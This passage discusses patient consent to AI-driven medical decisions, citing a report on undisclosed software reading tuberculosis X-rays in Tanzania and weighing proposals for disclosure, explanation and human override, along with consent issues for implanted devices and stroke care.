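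Consent is also separate from accuracy. Brown and Yamoah report that people screened for tuberculosis in Tanzania are not told that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. They propose telling patients when an AI makes the decision, explaining it in terms they can understand, and always allowing a human to override it. The first two are easy to do and hard to argue against. The third would be impractical in a clinic without a radiologist, unless the X-ray can be sent to one elsewhere, and there may be no time for it in an emergency.

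A patient with an ICD or an insulin pump can agree to automation beforehand and choose some of its limits. Many stroke patients can't speak, and nobody knows in advance who will have a stroke. Doctors can usually treat such a patient without consent because a reasonable person would want the treatment. A reasonable person might not want a machine to choose that treatment, however, and a hospital could ask the public about this before installing the system. Patients who consent to automation don't thereby agree to bear the consequences of a faulty device, and their agreement means little if the only alternative is no treatment.
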